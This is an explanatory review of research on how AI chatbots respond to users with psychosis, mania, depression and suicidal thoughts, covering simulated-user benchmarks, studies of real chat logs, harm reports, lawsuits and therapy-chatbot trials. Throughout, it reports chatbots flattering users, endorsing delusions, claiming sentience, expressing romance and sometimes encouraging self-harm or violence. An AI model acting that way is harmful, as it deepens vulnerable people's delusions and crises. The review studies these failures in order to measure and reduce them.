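Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Weaknesses also varied by model. Both Grok models did especially badly with mania, GPT-4o did worse with psychosis and mania than with OCD, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when the user wanted dependence or admiration. An overall ranking would not show these differences, which would matter to someone choosing a chatbot for a relative with bipolar disorder.

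Only two of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model, contained a reply that scored 7 or more before the final turn, compared with about 72% of conversations with the other eight chatbots. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced these turn-by-turn scores, and in a separate check, models rated their own output 0.9 points lower on average than other judges did. A bias of that size probably does not explain the difference between 2% and 72%. The overall ranking avoids this problem because its judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was not among the chatbots tested, and GPT-5.2 gave very similar scores when it repeated the judging.

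### How risk changed over a conversation

Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped the conversations into four patterns by how the scores changed. The risk stayed low throughout, built up gradually, rose soon after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. The last pattern shows that a chatbot can recover after a bad start. A test of single replies would miss most of the gradual cases.

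Most conversations ended before the tenth turn because the simulated user could stop once it had achieved its purpose. The researchers filled the missing turns with the last score. A reviewer objected that the chatbots might have recovered if the conversations had continued. The researchers then extended the conversations to ten turns, but the average score rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group.

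A simpler explanation for part of the rise is that the simulated users may have been asking for worse things by the eighth message than by the first, because they steered towards their goal, in several profiles "gradually". A chatbot that was equally agreeable throughout would then score worse as the conversation went on.

### Rewriting one message

The same reviewer raised the more basic objection that rising scores alone don't show a loop, in which the user and the chatbot influence each other, because the chatbot could be getting worse whatever the user says. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of 518 conversations. They then changed one message and let the conversation continue from there.

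In one version, they softened the user's message just before the bad reply, so that the user sounded less certain and more open to help. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In the other, they kept the user's message and replaced the bad reply with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies improved by 0.68 points on the ten-point scale at the next turn and by 0.42 points at the fifth.

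The published test statistics allow a rough comparison of the two effects. For paired measurements, the standardised effect is

*d* = *t* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of pairs. With 518 pairs, softening the user's message gives 38.29/√518, or about 1.7 standard deviations, and replacing the chatbot's reply gives 9.33/√518, or about 0.4. What the user had just said mattered far more than what the chatbot had said a turn earlier. One safer reply still helped, and the benefit lasted for several turns.

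Neither result establishes the full loop, which requires the chatbot's reply to change the user. Simulated users became only slightly less forceful after a safer reply, and they had been instructed to keep pressing anyway. A chatbot's own earlier messages also shape its next reply, so it may have been influencing itself even if the user did not change. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions about users would require more realistic simulations.

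### When distress comes with a delusion

SIM-VAIL varied the user's disorder and aims together with the content of the conversation. In *Lost in Delusion*, a June 2026 preprint, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues isolated the effect of delusions more cleanly. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional people, each with one of three delusions: that the AI is sentient or godlike, that they share a special bond with it, or that they have a spiritual mission. Each person had matching conversations with and without the delusion. Both versions began with the same small talk, and the person's distress rose on the same schedule over 16 turns, from none to thoughts of harming themselves or someone else. The study produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

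When the user was deluded, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B endorsed it in 41%, and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B) endorsed it in 53% to 61%.

Delusions also changed how often models directed users to help. In the most dangerous phase, OLMo 3 7B did so in 37.2% of replies to users who were only distressed, but in 8.3% of replies to users who were also deluded. The study's headline figure, a 4.5-fold reduction, comes from this one small model, which few people use for support. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B referred deluded users to help more often than the others. People who run small open models on their own computers, or use apps built on them, face a risk that users of the leading assistants largely avoid.

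### Why assessing distress did not close the gap

The weaker models could recognise the distress when asked. In the last four turns, they and the stronger models rated it as at least moderate in 88% to 99% of messages from deluded users, almost as often as for other users. So Aquilina and colleagues had the four open models assess the user's distress before each reply, and added the assessment to the model's instructions.

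The assessment helped users who were distressed but not deluded, cutting the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64%. For deluded users, the odds fell by only about 3% (an odds ratio of 0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97). The assessment made referrals more common overall, but it did not make the models less likely to endorse a delusion.

A likely reason is that a distress rating doesn't show whether the user's beliefs are true. If a model has already gone along with someone's claim to be on a spiritual mission, a high rating may lead it to comfort them as a suffering prophet. The conversations give some support for this. The longer a model had gone along with a delusion, the less likely it was to refer the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up "narrative debt". In conversations without delusions, going along with the user's account was associated with slightly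 more referrals (+0.26). These correlations don't establish that going along with a delusion reduces referrals, because a model that handles delusions poorly would produce both long runs of agreement and few referrals.

The only approach that significantly reduced agreement with delusions had the model check for a delusion and then write itself advice on how to respond. Even then, users with delusions got fewer referrals than users without them, and the checks were unreliable. OLMo 3 7B missed 80% of the deluded messages. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages from people who were distressed but not deluded. An app that relied on it might treat an unhappy user as psychotic.

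### Whether warmth is the problem

Chatbots may tend to agree with users partly because they are trained to sound caring. In a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by Aquilina and colleagues, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, including by affirming users' false beliefs. This is awkward for companies that sell companion chatbots, since warmth is a large part of the product.

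*Lost in Delusion* suggests that developers can make chatbots that validate users' feelings without endorsing their delusions. Among the open models, 73% to 81% of emotionally validating replies to deluded users also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm, but GPT-5.5 rarely endorsed a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was equally safe but more clinical in tone and more dismissive of users' feelings. Still, long runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer referrals for help, whether or not the user was deluded.

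This also matters when a person vents about the same grievance or failure many times. The closest test is SIM-VAIL's depressed user, who keeps saying that nothing will improve and that they are a burden. The chatbot can acknowledge the pain each time without agreeing that nothing will improve, and at some point it needs to ask about something else, such as what the person has eaten today or who they could ring. Chatbots did this less well when the depressed user presented the suffering as a mark of depth, and their replies shifted towards enabling self-harm.

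### Scenarios built from reported cases

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot may have contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and to write user messages in which the condition worsened in clinically recognised stages. Four models replied to the messages, and GPT-5-mini rated 37% of the replies as making further harm more likely and 53% as making it less likely.

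Helpfulness varied widely between models. Averaged over the six conditions, GPT-5's replies were helpful 86.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a version of Llama that hobbyists adapted for role play and companionship. The user's age, gender and income mattered much less, although replies to elderly users were somewhat worse.

GPT-5 also improved as the crisis deepened, from 76.4% helpful replies in the earliest stage to 93.0% in the fourth. Risk rose in SIM-VAIL, but the two tests escalate different things. Here the user's danger becomes more obvious, and safety training teaches models to look for that. SIM-VAIL's users avoid the most alarming requests and press for agreement. For a capable model, the riskiest part of a conversation may therefore be the long stretch before the user says anything alarming.

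The 37% figure is a weak estimate of harm. GPT-5-mini judged each reply without the earlier conversation, and its input included the scenario's expected bad outcome, which may have biased it toward finding faults. The models also ran without the hidden instructions that commercial products normally add.

### From simulated users to real people

None of these percentages measures how often conversations go wrong in ordinary use. SIM-VAIL's users were trying to draw out bad replies, and the University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as a measure of frequency. Real users may be less persistent, but they may also continue for much longer than ten or sixteen turns. People in some of the reported cases exchanged thousands of messages.

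Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate 375 exchanges, and the doctors gave the simulated user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism. The doctors' safety ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the model judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore predicted a doctor's opinion about as well as a second doctor would, but the doctors did not agree much. This makes a verdict on a single reply unreliable, though averages over hundreds of conversations can still be reliable. The doctors also saw only isolated exchanges, so their ratings do not confirm that conversations deteriorated.

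SIM-VAIL tested the chatbots through an API, without the apps' safeguards or memory. Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs suggests that the missing safeguards may matter little. Memory could help by showing that a user has asked about the lock every night this week, or it could do harm by carrying a delusion from one conversation into the next.

The largest gap in these studies is that the users were simulated, so their distress could not improve or worsen in response to the chatbot. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote the user's decline in advance. In *Lost in Delusion*, distress rose on a fixed schedule, and SIM-VAIL's users were instructed to persist. Even a perfect chatbot would have faced the same deterioration. The tests therefore show that some chatbots give replies that would be harmful according to clinical theory, but this still needs testing with people. Researchers could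 do this fairly safely with everyday worries by randomly assigning volunteers to a chatbot that keeps reassuring them or one that gently stops, then measuring their anxiety and their urge to ask again over the following days.

Real patients may also be harder to recognise than the simulated ones, who displayed textbook symptoms. At one large medical centre, 61% of the cases that doctors linked to chatbots involved a first episode of psychosis, according to Dolan's *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (2026). Many of these patients would have had no diagnosis to mention, so the chatbot would have had to detect signs of psychosis from the conversation alone.

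## What do real transcripts and reported cases of harm show?

Unlike simulations, transcripts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them show how real users reacted, sometimes over months. In many of these conversations, the chatbot claimed to be conscious and treated users' delusions as real discoveries, and its answers to suicidal statements were inconsistent. But most of this evidence comes from people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so it cannot establish how often such harm happens. It also rarely settles how much the chatbot contributed.

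### The chat logs of 19 users

The most detailed study of such transcripts is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. From September 2025 to January 2026, a Stanford-led team surveyed people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and asked them to upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from AI. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-5, although the researchers could not identify the model for nine of the users.

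The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots did, such as expressing isolation or endorsing a delusion. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message and the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. To check the results, researchers coded 560 messages themselves, and Gemini's coding matched their majority verdict 77.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566. Agreement among the researchers was only slightly higher, at 0.613. They also read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. Nobody checked the other codes message by message, so their percentages are approximate.

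Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. All 19 logs contained delusions because the researchers had excluded logs with no sign of them.

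Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within its next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Affection from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked for longer and become more affectionate.

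After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide. The chatbots handled violent thoughts worse, discouraging them in 16.7% of cases. The researchers report both 33.3% and 17% for how often the chatbots encouraged violence, so that rate is uncertain.

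### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Most of these logs come from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models would respond differently by replaying 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the users. For every user message, the tested model received the real transcript up to that point, with the original chatbot's earlier replies rather than its own, and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked that reply for one of 16 behaviours.

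Every model therefore received the same conversation, and its replies could not change what the user wrote next. A chatbot that might have calmed the user at the third message still had to answer the original fifteenth message, which the user wrote after another chatbot had agreed with the delusion several times.

| Share of replies that… | endorsed a delusion | claimed or implied sentience | expressed romantic interest | discouraged self-harm |
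|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies, but it did much better when the researchers tested it again. They picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so a second attempt was likely to look better even from the same model. The memory and hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may also have made the original replies worse. It is therefore fairer to compare newer models with the repeated GPT-4o test than with the original replies.

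By that measure, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had improved on nearly everything. It almost never endorsed a delusion, and it discouraged self-harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. The share of its replies that facilitated self-harm or violence fell from 6.7% to below 1%. Flattery declined less, and GPT-5.4 still praised or encouraged the user in 61.7% of replies to the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Some of this praise was harmless, such as a reply congratulating a user on 30 days of sobriety.

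Other companies' models improved less, and Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o did. Newer or larger models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9% of replies, up from 47.7% for its predecessor, and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest or close friendship more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer made no reliable difference. In one case, a Qwen model's reasoning treated the exchange as a story in which the model could call itself alive, although the user wanted to travel the world telling people about it.

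GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies when the researchers gave it only the excerpt, and in 41.1% when they added the 350 preceding messages. The chatbot's earlier bad replies do not fully explain this kind of change. After Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already occurred, each extra 100 messages still made discouragement of self-harm or violence about four percentage points less common and delusional content about four points more common.

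There are two reasons to be cautious about the 11-point rise. The longer test included only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, and their users may have been in a worse state to begin with. The score also covers every reply in an excerpt, so a reply counts as a failure if it does not repeat an earlier warning. Still, simulated conversations that stop after ten or sixteen turns would miss any such effect. *DelusionEval* also left out the memory features of commercial apps, and its newest models, from spring 2026, are older than several in *DistressBench*.

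### What 185 people reported

People who cannot or will not share their chat logs may still describe what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed accounts that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After duplicates and reports with too little detail were removed, the analysis included 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The median age was 35, and 68.1% of the reports involved ChatGPT.

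Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) described delusions. In half of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all reports, a relationship breakdown in 33.0% and job loss in 16.8%. Four reports described a death by suicide.

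Only 18.4% of the reports gave emotional support or mental health as a reason for using the chatbot. Companionship (20.0%) and creativity or leisure (19.5%) were slightly more common. People who came to harm often had not sought help with distress, so a safeguard that starts only when a user asks for emotional support would have missed many of them.

Relatives and friends mentioned isolation more often than users did, by 53.9 percentage points, and loss of insight more often by 37.9 points. A person in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, but relatives may also be more likely to report severe cases. The questions may also have contributed to the difference, since the form for relatives included direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether they had called the AI conscious or alive.

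In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update and introduced memory across conversations. The timing is consistent with these changes causing harm, but it could also reflect growing ChatGPT use and the form's opening in August 2025, since people were most likely to report recent events.

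Nobody verified the accounts. The Human Line Project supplied accounts for one study and some of the chat logs for the other, and *DelusionEval* reuses those chat logs. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their participants had come from separate sources.

### How chatbots answer vulnerable users in less extreme conversations

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts that another research team had collected, not transcripts from reports of harm. They contained about 47,000 turns. Some came from 145 usable conversations donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI. The rest came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that had memory and very few instructions.

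Gemini 3 Flash sorted the user's turns into five categories, such as inner distress and requests for help, and the chatbot's turns into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and emotional validation. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give a reply of type *a* after a user's turn of type *s*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the preferences that would explain it:

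π(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the estimated long-run value of that type of reply, and π is its probability. On conversations held back for testing, this method predicted replies about as well overall as counting how often each type had occurred, so readers can treat the results much like ordinary frequencies.

When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts covered 112 characters. These differences may partly reflect who used each chatbot and which conversations they donated.

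The results over time are more informative because they track the same model within the same study. Each week, GPT-4.1 became 8.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question about inner distress, a drop of about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. It also became 3.7 points more likely each week to set a limit, disagree or refer the user elsewhere, but very little of that increase was disagreement. More referral would be welcome if the chatbot had also kept asking how the person was. The mix of distressed and ordinary messages from users did not measurably change over the four weeks.

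In a more tentative analysis, Chu and colleagues found that when users described distressing events, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness. They did not measure changes in users' distress, so the audit does not show whether the difference in replies harmed anyone.

### Three cases

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR reported that she had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She had been confiding in a ChatGPT therapist character called Harry, and her parents learned of the nearly 1,800 pages of conversations months after her death. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she contacted it.

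Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Reiley and her husband decided not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs and signs that emerge over time, and to encourage users to contact a trusted person or a professional.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and gave him instructions for doing so. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement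 ahead of his safety.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. News coverage up to the start of December 2026 mentions no ruling or trial date.

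In the third case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg's delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because a similar one was under way in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he reasoned that what caused Adams' death might be a different question from what caused Soelberg's suicide.

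Many other families and users have sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco that October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the same proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed one of them, says it concerns the death of a 15-year-old. That week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, chiefly for claiming that its products were safe. A state could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

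### Did the chatbot contribute?

A transcript can show that a chatbot replied badly, but showing that the reply contributed to the harm requires estimating what would have happened without it. This is difficult because of how these cases come to light.

The studies of harm reports and delusional logs contain hardly anyone who came to no harm. Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages in the 19 logs, but they may be just as sycophantic with people who are fine. Researchers usually handle this with a case-control study, which compares harmed people with similar unharmed ones:

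odds ratio = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of harmed users whose chatbot did and did not behave in a certain way, and *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers for unharmed users. Suppose that 80% of harmed users had a highly sycophantic chatbot. If 80% of unharmed users did too, the odds ratio is 1 and sycophancy is not associated with harm. If only 50% of unharmed users did, the ratio is 4. The logs provide *a* and *b* but not *c* and *d*.

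Some users would also have died by suicide whatever the chatbot did. If ten in every 100,000 users die this way each year, which is close to the worldwide rate, there would be 100,000 such deaths a year among a billion users, and many of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. A few dozen lawsuits are compatible with a chatbot that has no effect on suicide or one that raises the rate by 1%. That increase would mean 1,000 more deaths a year, but few people would notice it in national statistics.

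People helped by a chatbot leave much less of a record than people harmed by one. Someone who took ChatGPT's suggestion to call a friend has no reason to file a complaint or contact a support group for harmed users. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 deaths and prevented 2,000, the public record would consist almost entirely of the 1,000 deaths it contributed to.

Earlier mental illness makes it harder to tell whether a chatbot caused the harm in an individual case. In the analysis by Morrin and colleagues, 32.4% of the reports mentioned a previous mental illness, but that figure is probably too low because the form for relatives had no question about it. Among users who reported their own cases, 54.7% had a psychiatric diagnosis. Illness can also lead to heavy chatbot use. A person entering a manic episode sleeps less and has more to say, so long conversations at night may be a symptom of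 the episode as well as a possible cause.

OpenAI's argument in the Raine case relies partly on earlier illness. But a person can be at risk already and still be harmed by what a chatbot tells them, just as a drug can be dangerous mainly to people with a weak heart. If chatbot use multiplies a group's risk by *RR*, then, under simple assumptions, the share of the harm in that group that would not otherwise have happened is

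(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

Nobody has yet measured how much chatbot use changes the risk of suicide for people with earlier suicidal thoughts. If it raised that risk by half (a relative risk of 1.5), a third of the suicides among users in this group would be due to the chatbot. Everyone in the group has had suicidal thoughts before, so that history can't be used to tell which deaths the chatbot contributed to.

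ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, which is also hard to interpret. These referrals count against the claim that it ignored the danger, but they also suggest that the system had many signs of a crisis while the conversations went on, and that repeating the advice did not work. Since a chatbot can refer someone to help and supply something harmful in the same reply, a court would need to read the text around each referral.

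Some kinds of evidence would make a contribution more likely in a single case:

- The complete log shows that the chatbot introduced a delusion or a plan before the user mentioned it.
- The user intended to tell someone, and the chatbot talked them out of it.
- Medical records or relatives' messages from the time show that symptoms began after heavy use.
- The symptoms faded when the person stopped using the chatbot and returned when they started again.

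The last of these is useful for delusions but not for deaths, and people may recover for other reasons, such as medication or sleep. Reiley's belief about her daughter is about the second. The log can show what the chatbot said about telling other people, but Rottenberg was also hiding her thoughts from her therapist, and nobody can know whether she would have spoken up without ChatGPT.

Evidence about the general effect would have to come from comparing groups of users. When a company changes a model, it could first release the new version to a randomly chosen share of users and check whether signs of delusion or suicidal intent change more among them than among everyone else. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have allowed a rougher comparison of users before, during and after its release. Only the companies have the data for these comparisons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through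 Human-LLM Chat Logs* asks them to share anonymised records of harm with independent scientists, along with borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use ended without harm. These cases would begin to supply the missing comparison group.

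## Does emotional support from a chatbot help?

Trials recruit people before anyone knows how they will fare, so unlike lawsuits and reports of harm, they can also detect benefits. People often feel better straight after talking to a chatbot, and over several weeks some chatbots have reduced symptoms of depression more than no treatment did. The evidence on loneliness is weaker and mixed. When researchers compared chatbots with another activity instead of nothing, they mostly found no clear advantage for the chatbots.

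### Relief after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared people who talked to an AI companion with people who did nothing, talked to a person or watched videos online. Those who talked to the companion felt less lonely after the session than before it. The researchers also analysed 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika. Nearly a fifth mentioned loneliness, and 89.2% of those were positive, compared with 64.1% of the rest. People who gave up on the app may be less likely to review it, but many users clearly value the companionship.

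Relief of this kind matters to someone who is awake and frightened at three in the morning, but it doesn't show that the person will be better off next month. The woman with OCD who kept asking about her front door felt better after every answer, even though the answers kept her problem going.

### A wellness app for students

Flourish is a phone app built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their mood, then suggests an activity, such as listing three good things or paying someone a compliment. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the app in autumn 2024 with 486 undergraduates at three US institutions. The researchers randomly assigned students either to use Flourish at least two days a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list with their college's usual support.

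For positive feelings, such as calm and cheerfulness, the researchers reported the difference as Cohen's *d*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

*d* = (mean of app users − mean of waiting list) / standard deviation

At week six, the effect size (*d*) was 0.33. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen app user would score higher than a randomly chosen student on the waiting list about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the app did nothing. On a scale from 0 to 36, app users' scores rose from 18.9 to 19.4, while scores in the waiting-list group fell from 18.5 to 17.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a decline during a stressful term.

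The effect on loneliness was smaller. On a scale from 3 to 9, loneliness scores fell from 5.58 to 5.10 among app users and from 5.60 to 5.40 among students on the waiting list. The extra improvement of 0.28 points is about 0.17 standard deviations. Flourish had no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings, but the researchers had not specifically recruited students who were unwell.

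Six of the eight main outcomes improved significantly relative to the waiting list, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.04. None would pass a strict correction for testing eight outcomes (0.05/8, or about 0.006). Six significant results out of eight would still be unusual if the app had no effect, even though related measures tend to move together.

Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third, Julian De Freitas, who also co-wrote *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest.

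### Treating depression and anxiety

Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, produced larger effects in people who were unwell. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 received Therabot and 104 joined a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, then stayed available without prompts for another four. On average, people used it for about six hours and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

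Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare users with their own starting scores, and people on the waiting list improved too. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports both groups' results on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, the effect of having Therabot was

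7.93 points (users' improvement) − 4.22 points (waiting list's improvement) = 3.71 points

About half of the users' improvement would therefore probably have happened without Therabot. The rest is still worthwhile, because the average user improved by more than the five points clinicians consider meaningful, while the average person on the waiting list did not. For anxiety, the effect size (*d*) was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. Researchers conventionally call effects of about this size large.

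Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, described the results as comparable to the best outpatient cognitive therapy. The trial did not assign anyone to a therapist, so this comparison relies on other studies with different patients. Heinz and colleagues recommend a direct comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), by July 2026 several more Therabot trials were finishing or about to start, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to bring the chatbot to the public.

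A later trial bears on whether a chatbot needs special training to have such an effect. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment to use a generative therapy chatbot called ChatMind, use ChatGPT or receive no treatment for three weeks. Participants in the ChatGPT group, who mostly used GPT-4o between late 2024 and early 2025, were told to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to an AI therapist.

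Compared with no treatment, ChatMind reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, the true difference between the chatbots could be about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so they may not work equally well. The trial found no sign that ChatMind, the specialised product, was better, even though a company connected with it helped recruit the participants. More people completed all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

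### Scripted and generative chatbots

Most trials of chatbots for mental health tested older technology. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants. The participants, described as adolescents and young adults, were aged 15 to 39, so the results provide little evidence about younger teenagers. Across the 21 trials that measured distress, chatbots reduced it by 0.35 standard deviations more than the control conditions did. The corresponding differences were 0.43 for depression and 0.37 for anxiety.

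The review covered three chatbot designs. Rule-based chatbots, tested in 18 trials, follow a script. Retrieval-based chatbots, tested in ten trials, choose the most suitable reply from a stored collection. Generative chatbots, tested in only three trials, compose new replies. Generative chatbots had the largest average effect on overall distress, but their effect on depression was so uncertain that it could have been zero. Retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest reliable effect on depression, and rule-based chatbots had a smaller but significant effect.

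Three trials are too few to rank generative systems, especially as one of them had unusual results. When Feng and colleagues left that trial out of the analysis of negative feelings, almost all the variation between the trials' results disappeared. Their search ended in January 2025, before the Therabot trial was published. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same product. Woebot's makers did this in 2023 with 160 adults, half of whom used a version with generative features. But the trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience*, was exploratory and lasted two weeks, with no follow-up.

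Feng and colleagues rated 25 of the 31 trials at high risk of bias, often because many participants dropped out or because people who knew they had received the treatment rated their own symptoms. They judged the certainty of the evidence low or very low. Even so, several analyses give similar estimates for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of 0.40 across ten trials, and *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports an effect of about 0.44 in the first trial of Woebot. These estimates are not fully independent, since reviews often include the same trials.

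The results for anxiety conflict. The analysis of cognitive behavioural chatbots found almost no effect (0.03) across eight trials, and Woebot's first trial found no significant difference.

### Loneliness over several weeks

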